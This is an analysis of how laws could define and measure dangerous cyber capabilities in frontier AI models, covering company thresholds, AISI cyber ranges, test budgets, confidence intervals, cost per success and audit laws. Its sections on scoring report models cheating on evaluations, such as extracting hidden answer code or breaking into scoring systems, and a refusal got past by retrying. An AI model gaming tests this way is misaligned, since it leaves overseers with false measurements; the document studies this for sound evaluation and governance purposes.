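An ability definition lets the regulator prove its case before release, by having experts work with the model. If the definition covers what the model does alone, they have to show that it can do it. If it covers help, they also need to know who is getting the help, what to compare it with and how much is enough. Most companies leave at least one of these open, as the wording that *Toward Risk Thresholds* collected in January 2026 shows:

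| Threshold | Who attacks | Compared with what | How much help | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | "Existing bottlenecks", with no date | Removes them | Scale up cyber operations, for instance by automating them from start to finish |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model alone | Not applicable | Not applicable | Attack many hardened systems through unknown flaws, or carry out novel attacks |
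| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Not stated | Not stated | "Sufficient uplift" | High-impact attacks that add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, policy version 2.2 | Not stated | Not stated | "Significantly enhance or automate" | Sophisticated destructive attacks, such as complex malware or extensive hidden intrusions |
| Amazon, Critical | Someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of cyber offence | Public research and tools | "Material uplift" | Find new high-value flaws and automate attacks on them |
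| Microsoft, High | Someone with low to medium skill | Not stated | "Meaningful uplift" | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Someone with low skill, or a well-resourced expert | Not stated | "Meaningful uplift", or enough to enable the expert | Exploit major flaws, or use novel strategies on hardened targets |
| Magic, Critical (in part) | A malicious expert | Cost without the model | At least ten times cheaper | Find zero-days or break critical infrastructure |
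| G42 | Not stated | Not stated | Automation | Powerful attacks that could cause critical damage |
| Meta, first cyber level | The model alone | Black-market prices | "Significantly less" cost, or a short time | Take over a fully patched corporate network |

Meta has two further thresholds. One covers finding and exploiting critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them. The other covers large-scale fraud and is the only threshold in the collection mainly about deceiving people. At that time, xAI relied on a basic refusal policy for cyber. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA acknowledged the risk but had not set a threshold.

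Some of this wording has changed or soon will. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy in February 2026. In December 2025, it had published a separate compliance framework with cyber tiers that take account of novelty, persistence and the extent of automation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which mostly dates from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its thresholds. OpenAI still applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra two weeks later, and it doesn't appear to have published a replacement since.

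Amazon's wording is among the easiest to test. A tester could recruit 40 people with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, give half of them the model and the other half only public tools, and count how many in each group find a new high-value flaw and automate an attack on it. The drafter would still need to replace "material" with a number. Google DeepMind's wording doesn't specify whom to recruit, and because it refers to expected harm, the regulator would have to prove a forecast of harm as well as the model's ability.

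The missing date in OpenAI's High threshold also matters. Suppose three companies release models that automate most of the work of an attack. A fourth company's equally capable model arguably removes no "existing" bottleneck, because the first three already removed it. OpenAI avoids this problem in its biological threshold by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021. *Toward Risk Thresholds* similarly warns that if companies compare each new model with earlier AI models, a growing danger can look like ordinary progress.

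*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and objects that it requires automation, even though a model might greatly help human attackers before it automates anything. OpenAI could reply that its wording, "including by automating", makes automation only an example. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could argue that automation is required. An ability definition can therefore be too broad or too narrow, depending on who applies it.

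OpenAI has dealt with some of the doubt by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, more than three weeks before it designated the model. A regulator could much more easily prove that a developer had failed to rule out an ability than prove that the model had it.

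### Naming the test result

Under a test-result definition, the regulator has to prove that somebody ran the named tasks properly and that the model reached the score. It can do this before release. It doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, because the lawmaker has already decided that a model with this score counts as dangerous, and the regulator has to enforce that decision even if it was wrong.

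None of the thresholds in the table is a score. Axios reported that OpenAI's capture-the-flag results rose steeply during 2025, but because OpenAI's High threshold has no score attached, nobody could tell from those results how close the models were to it. Meta comes closest to naming a test. It links its first cyber level to the ability to complete complex capture-the-flag challenges reliably, at a professional level. A tester could check this by comparing a model with professionals on a set of challenges, though solving puzzles is very different from taking over a company's network.

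METR's template names two public benchmarks, Cybench and eyeballvul, as examples of tests a developer might run, but warns that scores on them don't map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm. Anyone who wrote "40% on Cybench" into a law would therefore have no good way to defend choosing 40% over 30% or 60%.

The drafter has some control over which way a test errs. An easy test catches too many models, because plenty of fairly harmless ones can solve simple puzzles, though a model that fails is unlikely to manage a real attack. A hard, realistic test catches too few. A model that breaks into five fully patched products clearly has a dangerous ability, but one that fails may only have needed another week or a better debugger. The easy test is a better trigger for cheap duties, such as further testing. Developers will push for the hard test as the trigger for expensive duties, and the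 drafter should expect some dangerous models to fall below that threshold.

A score is also much less useful if outsiders can't reproduce it. OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own values, but they came from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. A cyber score from a private test would have the same problem, although the proposal isn't specific to cyber.

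### Turning the Critical threshold into a test

OpenAI's Critical threshold shows what a drafter gains and loses by making an ability testable. A model can reach it by finding zero-days "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turning them into working attacks "without human intervention". It can also reach it by devising and carrying out "novel strategies" against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Other testable readings are possible besides those proposed here.

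"Many" could be defined as at least five of ten products that an outside body draws at random from a published list of browsers, operating systems, network gateways and industrial controllers. But this counts all products equally, even though a flaw in a phone's operating system might expose a billion devices and a flaw in a rare pump controller only a few hundred. Random sampling can also give the wrong result. Most people would say that a model that can break 40% of the products on a long list can break many of them, but it would break fewer than five of the ten in about 63% of draws.

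To make "hardened" measurable, the tester could use the newest release of each product, with every patch installed and the manufacturer's recommended security settings switched on. Meta's wording is already close to this, with full patching and multi-factor login as examples. This definition mainly leaves out the staff at a well-protected company who watch for intruders and shut them out, and no list of settings can replace them. The vague word "hardened" also stays useful for longer, because settings that count as hardened in 2026 may be too weak in 2028.

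Taken literally, "all severity levels" is odd because it would exclude a model that found only critical flaws. Security teams commonly rate flaws as low, medium, high or critical. A more sensible test would require a working attack on at least one critical flaw. However, OpenAI probably meant that the model can exploit every kind of flaw, since its explanation of the risk refers to exploits "for all software", and one critical attack wouldn't show that. The test would also miss a model that links three medium flaws into a break-in as damaging as one through a critical flaw.

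"Without human intervention" is the easiest phrase to test. The tester gives one instruction, sends nothing more and keeps a complete log. However, a model that needed its questions answered twice a day would fail the test despite being almost as dangerous as one that passed, since a real attacker would hardly mind answering them. A limit on human time, such as 30 minutes per working attack, would preserve more of the phrase's meaning, but the tester would then have to decide how skilled the helper may be.

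When OpenAI designated Astra, it described a model that can work "without a person guiding each step", which could include a model that a person guides at some steps. The description is weak evidence of how OpenAI reads the threshold internally, because it was a plain-language summary that left out the severity levels. But it shows how easily the meaning shifts when someone restates an ability.

"Novel" is the hardest term to measure. A tester could check each step of an attack against a public catalogue of known techniques, such as MITRE ATT&CK, and call the attack novel if a step is missing from it. But most new attacks recombine old techniques, so this check could miss a brilliant plan and count a trivial variation as novel. OpenAI considers novel operations the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce, which presumably leaves defenders unprepared. A better test might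 therefore be whether the attack gets past defenders who have prepared for every technique in the catalogue. This measures surprise fairly well, but the result depends on how good the defenders are.

Even a perfect test of novelty would miss ten thousand routine ransomware attacks, because they need no novel strategy. *Toward Risk Thresholds* criticises companies for concentrating on new and extreme threats, because AI could also do great damage by making ordinary attacks cheaper and more common. OpenAI's High threshold is meant to cover this danger, so a drafter who borrowed only the Critical wording would leave it out.

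The testable version of the first route covers a model that, after one instruction and with no further help, produces working attacks on unknown flaws in five of ten fully patched products, including at least one critical flaw. A regulator could prove in court that a model meets this definition. A model would miss it on two counts if it broke only four of the ten products and an engineer restarted it once along the way. But if those four included the most widely used phone system, it would be hard to argue that the model is safe to release without safeguards.

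These losses add up because a model has to meet every condition. If each of the four readings wrongly excludes one dangerous model in ten, and the errors are independent, the definition covers 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of dangerous models. It misses about a third of them, even though each reading looks reasonable by itself.

### "Measurable" tiers without a number

In its governance framework, OpenAI describes its three cyber tiers as a system that "seeks to quantify" what models can do, and calls them "measurable thresholds". The tiers themselves contain no number and no named test:

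- **Tier 1** covers help equivalent to public resources, but also "material technical assistance" to active operations that use known methods. One of the examples is a coordinated campaign against several organisations, so a model can be a good deal of use to attackers and still be in the lowest tier.
- **Tier 2** covers "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks, and otherwise closely follows the High threshold. Its examples include long, stealthy campaigns and some technical novelty in finding and exploiting flaws.
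- **Tier 3** repeats the Critical threshold. The examples add that the model can adapt to hardened defences and sustain an operation without human help.

The EU Code requires tiers to be measurable. On the strict reading from the previous section, a tier needs a named test and a pass mark, so the published text doesn't comply. On the lenient reading, expert judgment is enough, so Tier 3 probably complies, because experts can watch a model attack real products and say what it achieved. The line between Tiers 1 and 2 is harder to defend even on the lenient reading, because two experts could see the same model help the same gang and disagree about whether the help was "material" or "substantial".

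OpenAI's best defence is that it sets threshold scores for its proxy tests in advance, even though the tiers don't include them. The governance framework is also only the public summary of the fuller document that the Code requires. If that document ties each tier to a test and a score, the AI Office can check them, and OpenAI may satisfy even the strict reading. The final decision would still rest on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", but the Code allows developers to consider more than the tiers.

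This defence doesn't work in California, where the law requires OpenAI to publish and follow the governance framework itself. European pressure for measurable tiers therefore helps the Californian Attorney General only if the numbers appear in the public version. OpenAI could add to each tier of that version the tests it uses and the scores that lead it to investigate further. It might reasonably keep some of the tasks secret, but the Attorney General could still see from the scores what the company had promised.

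### How companies scored on numerical thresholds

Other companies have the same gap. In a study that first appeared in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI rated the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

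One criterion was whether a company had set numerical thresholds for all the risks it covers. A company could get some credit for naming a benchmark without a pass mark. Even so, no company scored above 25%:

| Score for numerical thresholds | Companies |
|---|---|
| 25% | Amazon, Anthropic, Magic, OpenAI |
| 10% | G42, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| 0% | Cohere, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA |

The companies did better on thresholds in words, where Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each scored 50%.

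The scores cover every type of risk, so they may make the cyber thresholds look better than they are. In OpenAI's framework, the researchers highlight a number from the threshold for AI self-improvement, which involves producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's cyber thresholds have no similar number.

The researchers acknowledge that scoring also took judgment. They gave Meta zero, although one of its cyber scenarios specifies flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. *Toward Risk Thresholds* treats that figure as one of the industry's few quantitative elements. The researchers rated only the frameworks, so a company with exact pass marks in an internal document would get no credit for them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, though G42 still did poorly on this criterion.

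A company that matched the best competitor on each governance criterion would score 75% for governance, but matching the best competitor on numerical thresholds would score only 25%. The researchers suggest that companies could adopt good governance practices from other industries immediately, whereas the methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

### Whether early numbers fix the wrong line

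If those methods don't exist yet, choosing a number now could do harm. The number would reflect whatever testers could measure that year, and staff might keep working towards it after learning that the danger was elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues report the view that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. They accept that flexible wording may suit companies that are still learning, but add that it suits outside enforcement much less well.

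A wrong numerical threshold can be worse than a vague definition. If the threshold is too low, developers spend money guarding harmless models and lose respect for the rule. If it is too high, a dangerous model appears to have official clearance, whereas a regulator with a vague definition could still argue that the model is covered.

Companies have dropped some of their early numerical thresholds. In 2023 OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks, but it later removed the figure, and *Toward Risk Thresholds* says the reason is unknown. Google DeepMind replaced two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks with one that has none. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework in February 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework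 in August omitted those thresholds.

People who favour flexibility could say that xAI's number was too low and the company was right to drop it. A critic could say that the number worked, because it flagged a model the company wanted to sell. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell learning from backsliding when a company changes its framework without a change log and reasons. They contrast such changes with Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally, which Anthropic explained publicly at length.

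The xAI case also shows that early numbers can be useful even if they are poor. Outsiders could see that Grok 4 had passed the draft thresholds because xAI had stated them as numbers. If the draft had said "meaningful uplift" and the final version "substantial uplift", nobody could have told whether the threshold had moved or whether Grok 4 had passed it. The risk of choosing a bad number is therefore a better reason to let the developer change it than to leave it out, provided the developer publishes the old figure, the new one and the evidence for the change.

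## Setting a pass mark that different testers would reach

A numerical threshold settles a dispute only if two competent testers would get similar results from the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported no successful attacks by the model on fully hardened targets. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the same model had broken into a hardened simulated network in every run it completed. Both findings can be right, because the testers used different targets. But if a law had imposed duties on any model that "defeats a hardened target", Astra would have been exempt under Irregular's test and covered under AISI's.

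### A 32-step attack on a company network

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" illustrates what a pass mark has to specify. It simulates a company network with four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

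Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

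The network in The Last Ones has no human defenders or defensive software, and the test doesn't penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, and said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. A pass mark based on this test would measure danger only to poorly protected companies, however carefully a drafter worded it.

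AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy's machines run automatic protection, but there is still no person or AI responding to an attack.

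*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now probably need active defenders, but acknowledges that such tests cost much more and depend on the defenders' skill. This makes a common pass mark hard to set, because two testers who hire different defenders are running different tests. The drafter could require every tester to use the same defensive software, which would make the test repeatable but less like facing a security team that adapts.

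### Conditions that change the score

Before a score can carry legal weight, the drafter has to specify the tasks, the number of attempts, the token and time limits, the tools, whether safeguards are on, and what counts as success. Each of these can change whether a model reaches the pass mark.

Even the task is hard to specify exactly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a mistake in the setup of Zero Energy's router that let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. A second tester who built the range from a written description would probably set up the router correctly, and might get a lower score. The definition should therefore name a version of the range, and testers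 should run exact copies of it.

The budget probably matters most. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. If the cap had been 50 million and the model had worked the same way, at most 6 of its 12 successes would have remained. A 40-hour time limit would likewise have turned at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes into failures, because its median run took 42.6 hours.

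McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect across seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models they examined were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Extra tokens made almost no difference on some other benchmarks, so a drafter can't apply one correction to every test. Newer models also tended to reach higher scores at large budgets, which means a fixed cap may understate ability more with each generation.

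Their method gives the drafter a way to check whether a budget was large enough. It compares the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

growth at the cap = (score at cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Growth in the score is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues describe growth below one point as weak. If a model scores 58% at 50 million tokens and 61% at 100 million, growth is 3 ÷ 0.301 (log₁₀ 2, because the tokens doubled), or about 10 points. At that rate of growth, the tester stopped too early to say what the model can't do.

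When AISI measures progress over time, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, because without a cap the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate the trend. AISI says this understates what they can do. The low cap makes sense for comparing models from different years, but a hazard definition needs a much larger budget, since attackers don't have to stop at 2.5 million tokens.

Feedback can matter as much as budget. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and either told them whether each answer was right or only confirmed that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, repeated attempts added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. In the cyber tests, models were told whether they had completed the task but got no hints about partial progress. That seems fair for a break-in, where an attacker can usually tell whether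 it worked, but it would be less fair for a task like finding the one valuable document among thousands.

AISI gave the models in Zero Energy a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. It noted that better agent software or a person steering the model could improve the results, and attackers may gain even more from their own tuning. If a drafter specifies the exact toolkit, scores will be comparable but may understate the danger. The drafter could require every tester to use a standard toolkit, but also count a pass achieved with a better one.

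There is a strong case for testing models with their safeguards off. Suppose developers must install safeguards on any model that meets the definition, and testers leave the safeguards on. The model refuses to attack anything and falls below the pass mark, so the developer has no duty to keep the safeguards that made it refuse. AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so its results don't show what an ordinary customer can get them to do. A regulator needs a separate test for that, after it has decided whether the duties apply.

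A refusal shouldn't count as a failed attempt either. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

### How much ten attempts can show

Even when two testers use identical conditions, luck can give them different scores. A model's true success rate is the share of attempts it would complete if the testers could go on forever, and ten attempts give only a rough estimate of it. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate how rough. If a model succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the ends of the interval are:

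(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 successes in 10, the interval is centered on 0.356 and extends 0.248 to each side, so the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 60%.

| Model | Range | Attempts completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
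| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

Suppose a law sets the pass mark at 50%. The newer Mythos Preview scores above it and GPT-5.5 scores below it, so Anthropic has to delay its release and OpenAI doesn't. But 50% is inside both models' intervals, so the results can't show that their true rates are on different sides of the mark. If the true rates were the same, luck alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time, given nine successes in the 20 attempts.

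Two testers could also disagree about the same model. If its true success rate is exactly 50%, a tester will see five or more successes in ten attempts about 62% of the time, so two honest testers would reach opposite verdicts about 47% of the time.

More attempts would narrow the interval, and they aren't very expensive. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the interval runs from just above 50% to 69%, so the model has clearly passed. AISI put the cost of a full run on The Last Ones at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At that price, 100 runs cost $8,500, plus the computers and staff, which is little compared with the cost of holding back a release or the EU's fines. Time may be the tighter limit because, as Ghanem explained, testers often have only a short window with a model before its release, though they can save time by running many copies of the range at once.

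The drafter also has to decide whether duties apply when the result is uncertain. With ten attempts, any result from two to eight successes leaves 50% inside the interval. With 100 attempts, only results from 41 to 59 do. If duties apply only when the whole interval is above 50%, a developer whose model succeeds eight times out of ten escapes them, and has an incentive to run as few attempts as possible. The alternative is to apply duties unless the whole interval is below 50%. A developer with two successes out of ten would then be covered, but could pay for more attempts to show that its model is below the line. The second rule is better because it encourages developers to test more.

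Government testers have already published such intervals. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, includes 95% intervals for the models' scores at writing working attacks.

### What a run of failures proves

Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its full-length attempts at The Last Ones, but it may still be able to take over the network some of the time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten independent failures is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. Ten failures therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 26%. A model that could take over such a network in one of every four attempts would be very useful to a criminal.

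To bring the limit below 5%, the tester needs n attempts with no successes, where n is large enough for 0.95ⁿ to fall below 0.05. That takes 59 attempts, which cost about $5,000 at $85 each. Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 attempts and about $25,000.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, so the tester must reset the range between attempts. They also apply only to the conditions tested. Fifty-nine failures with a budget of 2.5 million tokens are weak evidence about what a model could do with 100 million.

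A model can also fail a test repeatedly for a reason that has little to do with the danger being tested. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint never finished Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. If every attempt stops at the same office computer, testers learn no more about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment from a thousand attempts than from ten. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

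In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI noted that a stall alone doesn't show whether a model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going. The difference matters because a human attacker could supply the plan. Before anyone treats failure as proof of safety, testers should read the logs, restart the model just past the obstacle and see how far it gets.

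### Deciding what counts as success

Testers can agree on all the conditions above and still report very different numbers, because models sometimes cheat. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, meaning how long a task takes a human when the model completes it half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

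The result depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

If a law had set its threshold at 50 hours, the model would have been below it under METR's standard rule and above it under either alternative. A company's lawyers could dispute which rule applies as much as they could dispute the meaning of "significant uplift". METR itself doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is partly why the second interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

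A lawmaker can settle the legal dispute by choosing a scoring rule before the test, though that doesn't make the score a better measure of what the model can do.

Cheating is common enough in cyber tests to affect whether a model passes. AISI found it in 14.1% of GPT-5.4's runs and 7.8% of Mythos Preview's, according to The Decoder. If those rates applied independently to each attempt, the chance of at least one case of cheating in a ten-attempt test would be about 78% for GPT-5.4 and 56% for Mythos Preview. If the pass mark is five successes out of ten, a dispute over whether to count one run can decide the result.

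In cyber tests, treating every cheat as just a failure can hide evidence of hacking ability. A model that breaks into the scoring system instead of taking over the simulated company has still broken into a computer that its testers meant to protect. The drafter could count the attempt as a failure on the task but require the tester to investigate how the model broke in and report the break-in separately. The score would then still measure performance on the task, and the regulator would learn about the attack.

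The pass mark also needs a rule for runs that end early. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every *completed* run. If a model succeeds in eight of ten runs and the other two crash, one tester could report 100% and another 80%. Testers should replace runs that crash because of the equipment, and count a run as a failure if the model used up its budget.

Under a pass mark for The Last Ones, duties might then apply unless the developer shows that the 95% interval for the rate of complete takeovers is wholly below 50%. The developer would need at least 100 fresh attempts on a named version of the range, with the standard toolkit, safeguards off and at least 100 million tokens per attempt. Two testers who followed that wording would usually agree on the result, though it is harder to explain why the line should be 50%.

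### Counting what a success costs

An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need to succeed in half of the attempts. For such attackers, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Irregular sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in how developers and regulators measure risk, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

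In one of Irregular's challenges, a model had to exploit a misused encryption scheme. It succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so the average cost per success was $3.81 ÷ 0.017, or about $224. In a harder challenge, which involved moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw, a 4.16% success rate at $40.18 per run came to about $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved, because many criminals could afford these amounts.

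With this measure, the drafter can base the pass mark on something outside the test, such as how much a criminal gang would pay to take over a small company's network. If that amount is $10,000, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts at $85 each meets the mark, because each success costs $8,500 on average. The same model would fall far short of a pass mark set at a 50% success rate.

Measuring success by its cost also changes how a tester should report failure. Irregular points out that a task unsolved after $10,000 of attempts is very different from one abandoned after $2. Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at The Last Ones, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, so at $85 per run a success might cost as little as $330. As a rule of thumb, when every attempt fails, the tester can be 95% confident only that a success costs more than about a third of the money spent.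 To show that a model is on the safe side of a $10,000 threshold, a developer would have to spend about $30,000 on attempts without a success.

Cheap models look more dangerous on this measure. AISI estimated that a full run on The Last Ones cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, about one-seventieth of the price for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's model did not get as far through the range, but if it succeeded once in 100 attempts, a takeover would cost $119 on average.

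Prices are also the measure's main weakness as a legal test. If the price of running a model falls by 90%, the model can cross the threshold without changing. That may be the right result, because attackers can do more with the same money, but a developer can't plan around a threshold that moves with its competitors' prices. Irregular suggests that evaluators could rerun their tests regularly or report token counts alongside dollar costs. A drafter could require both, and set the price for legal purposes once a year.

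Some attackers also care little about cost. A government agency trying to get into one particular ministry can afford thousands of attempts, but the first failure may alert the defenders and lead them to block further attempts. Irregular accepts that the chance of succeeding within a few attempts can matter more in such cases. A drafter worried about both criminals and states would need two pass marks: a cost per success for attacks that can be repeated cheaply, and a success rate over the first few attempts for the rest. The test for the second pass mark would have to include someone who notices failed attempts.

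## Making results auditable and comparable between developers

Supporters of measurable definitions expect them to let outsiders check a developer's results and compare them with its rivals'. Outsiders need a clear pass mark to do either, but a pass mark alone isn't enough.

### What an auditor would need

Suppose a developer reports 38 complete takeovers in 100 attempts on a simulated network, and the law imposes duties at 50%. To confirm the figure, and not merely that somebody wrote it down, an outside auditor needs five things:

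1. **The frozen version of the test.** A copy of AISI's Zero Energy range without the router mistake, for example, would measure something else.
2. **Full transcripts of every attempt, including the discarded ones.** Otherwise the developer could have made 300 attempts and reported the worst 100. The transcripts also show whether a "failed" attempt was really a break-in to the scoring system.
3. **The settings.** These include the token and time limits, the agent software, the prompts and any feedback that the model received.
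4. **Access to the model with the fewest safeguards.** The version on sale may refuse to attack anything. The auditor also needs the same checkpoint, since a later version of Mythos Preview did twice as well as the first.
5. **The right to rerun the test.** The auditor should be able to add attempts or raise the budget.

An auditor may find it easier to rerun a test than to read its transcripts. A hundred attempts at 100 million tokens each could produce 10 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 500,000 hours to read. The auditor will need software to pick out the passages that matter.

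*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5.5's result on AISI's range The Last Ones as 2 takeovers in 10 runs, a figure from the safety report that OpenAI released with the model. In May, AISI published a result of 3 in 10. The difference could come from luck, a different checkpoint or a recount of one doubtful run, and nobody can tell which from the totals alone.

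### What the new audit laws check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The governor signed the bill in July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

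The audit covers compliance with the part of the act that requires developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The auditor therefore checks whether the company kept promises it chose for itself. The auditor can check a promise that names a test and a pass mark, but will have the same trouble as California's Attorney General in checking one about "meaningful" uplift.

The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. That probably covers transcripts and settings, because without them the auditor couldn't tell whether the developer ran the promised test. "Materials" is harder to read as including the model itself, and the act gives the auditor no express right to rerun any test.

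The developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes, copy documents or remove them from the building. This is reasonable because the transcript of a successful attack shows how to repeat it. But an auditor who leaves with no records will find it hard to defend a disputed finding.

In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire them. Under the first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing a model's risks and choosing the metrics for doing so. Applicants must disclose the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Such an auditor could well measure what a model can do. If someone sues a developer over harm, an audit under a standard that the agency has identified counts as evidence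 but doesn't decide the case.

The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must report any material gaps in their access and keep the evidence behind their results for ten years.

AB 1405 also bars most auditors from evaluating an assessment that they designed or ran for the same developer. This protects independence, but it narrows the choice of auditors for cyber testing, where few firms can build a realistic range. A developer that hires the best of these firms to test its model can't then ask it to audit those tests.

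An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards audit requirements. For now, California has rules for auditors but does not require frontier developers to use auditors.

The White House accord is weaker still. Six companies signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In the wording given in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company is to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company's own staff monitor what the model can do. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the signatories will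 meet to work on standards.

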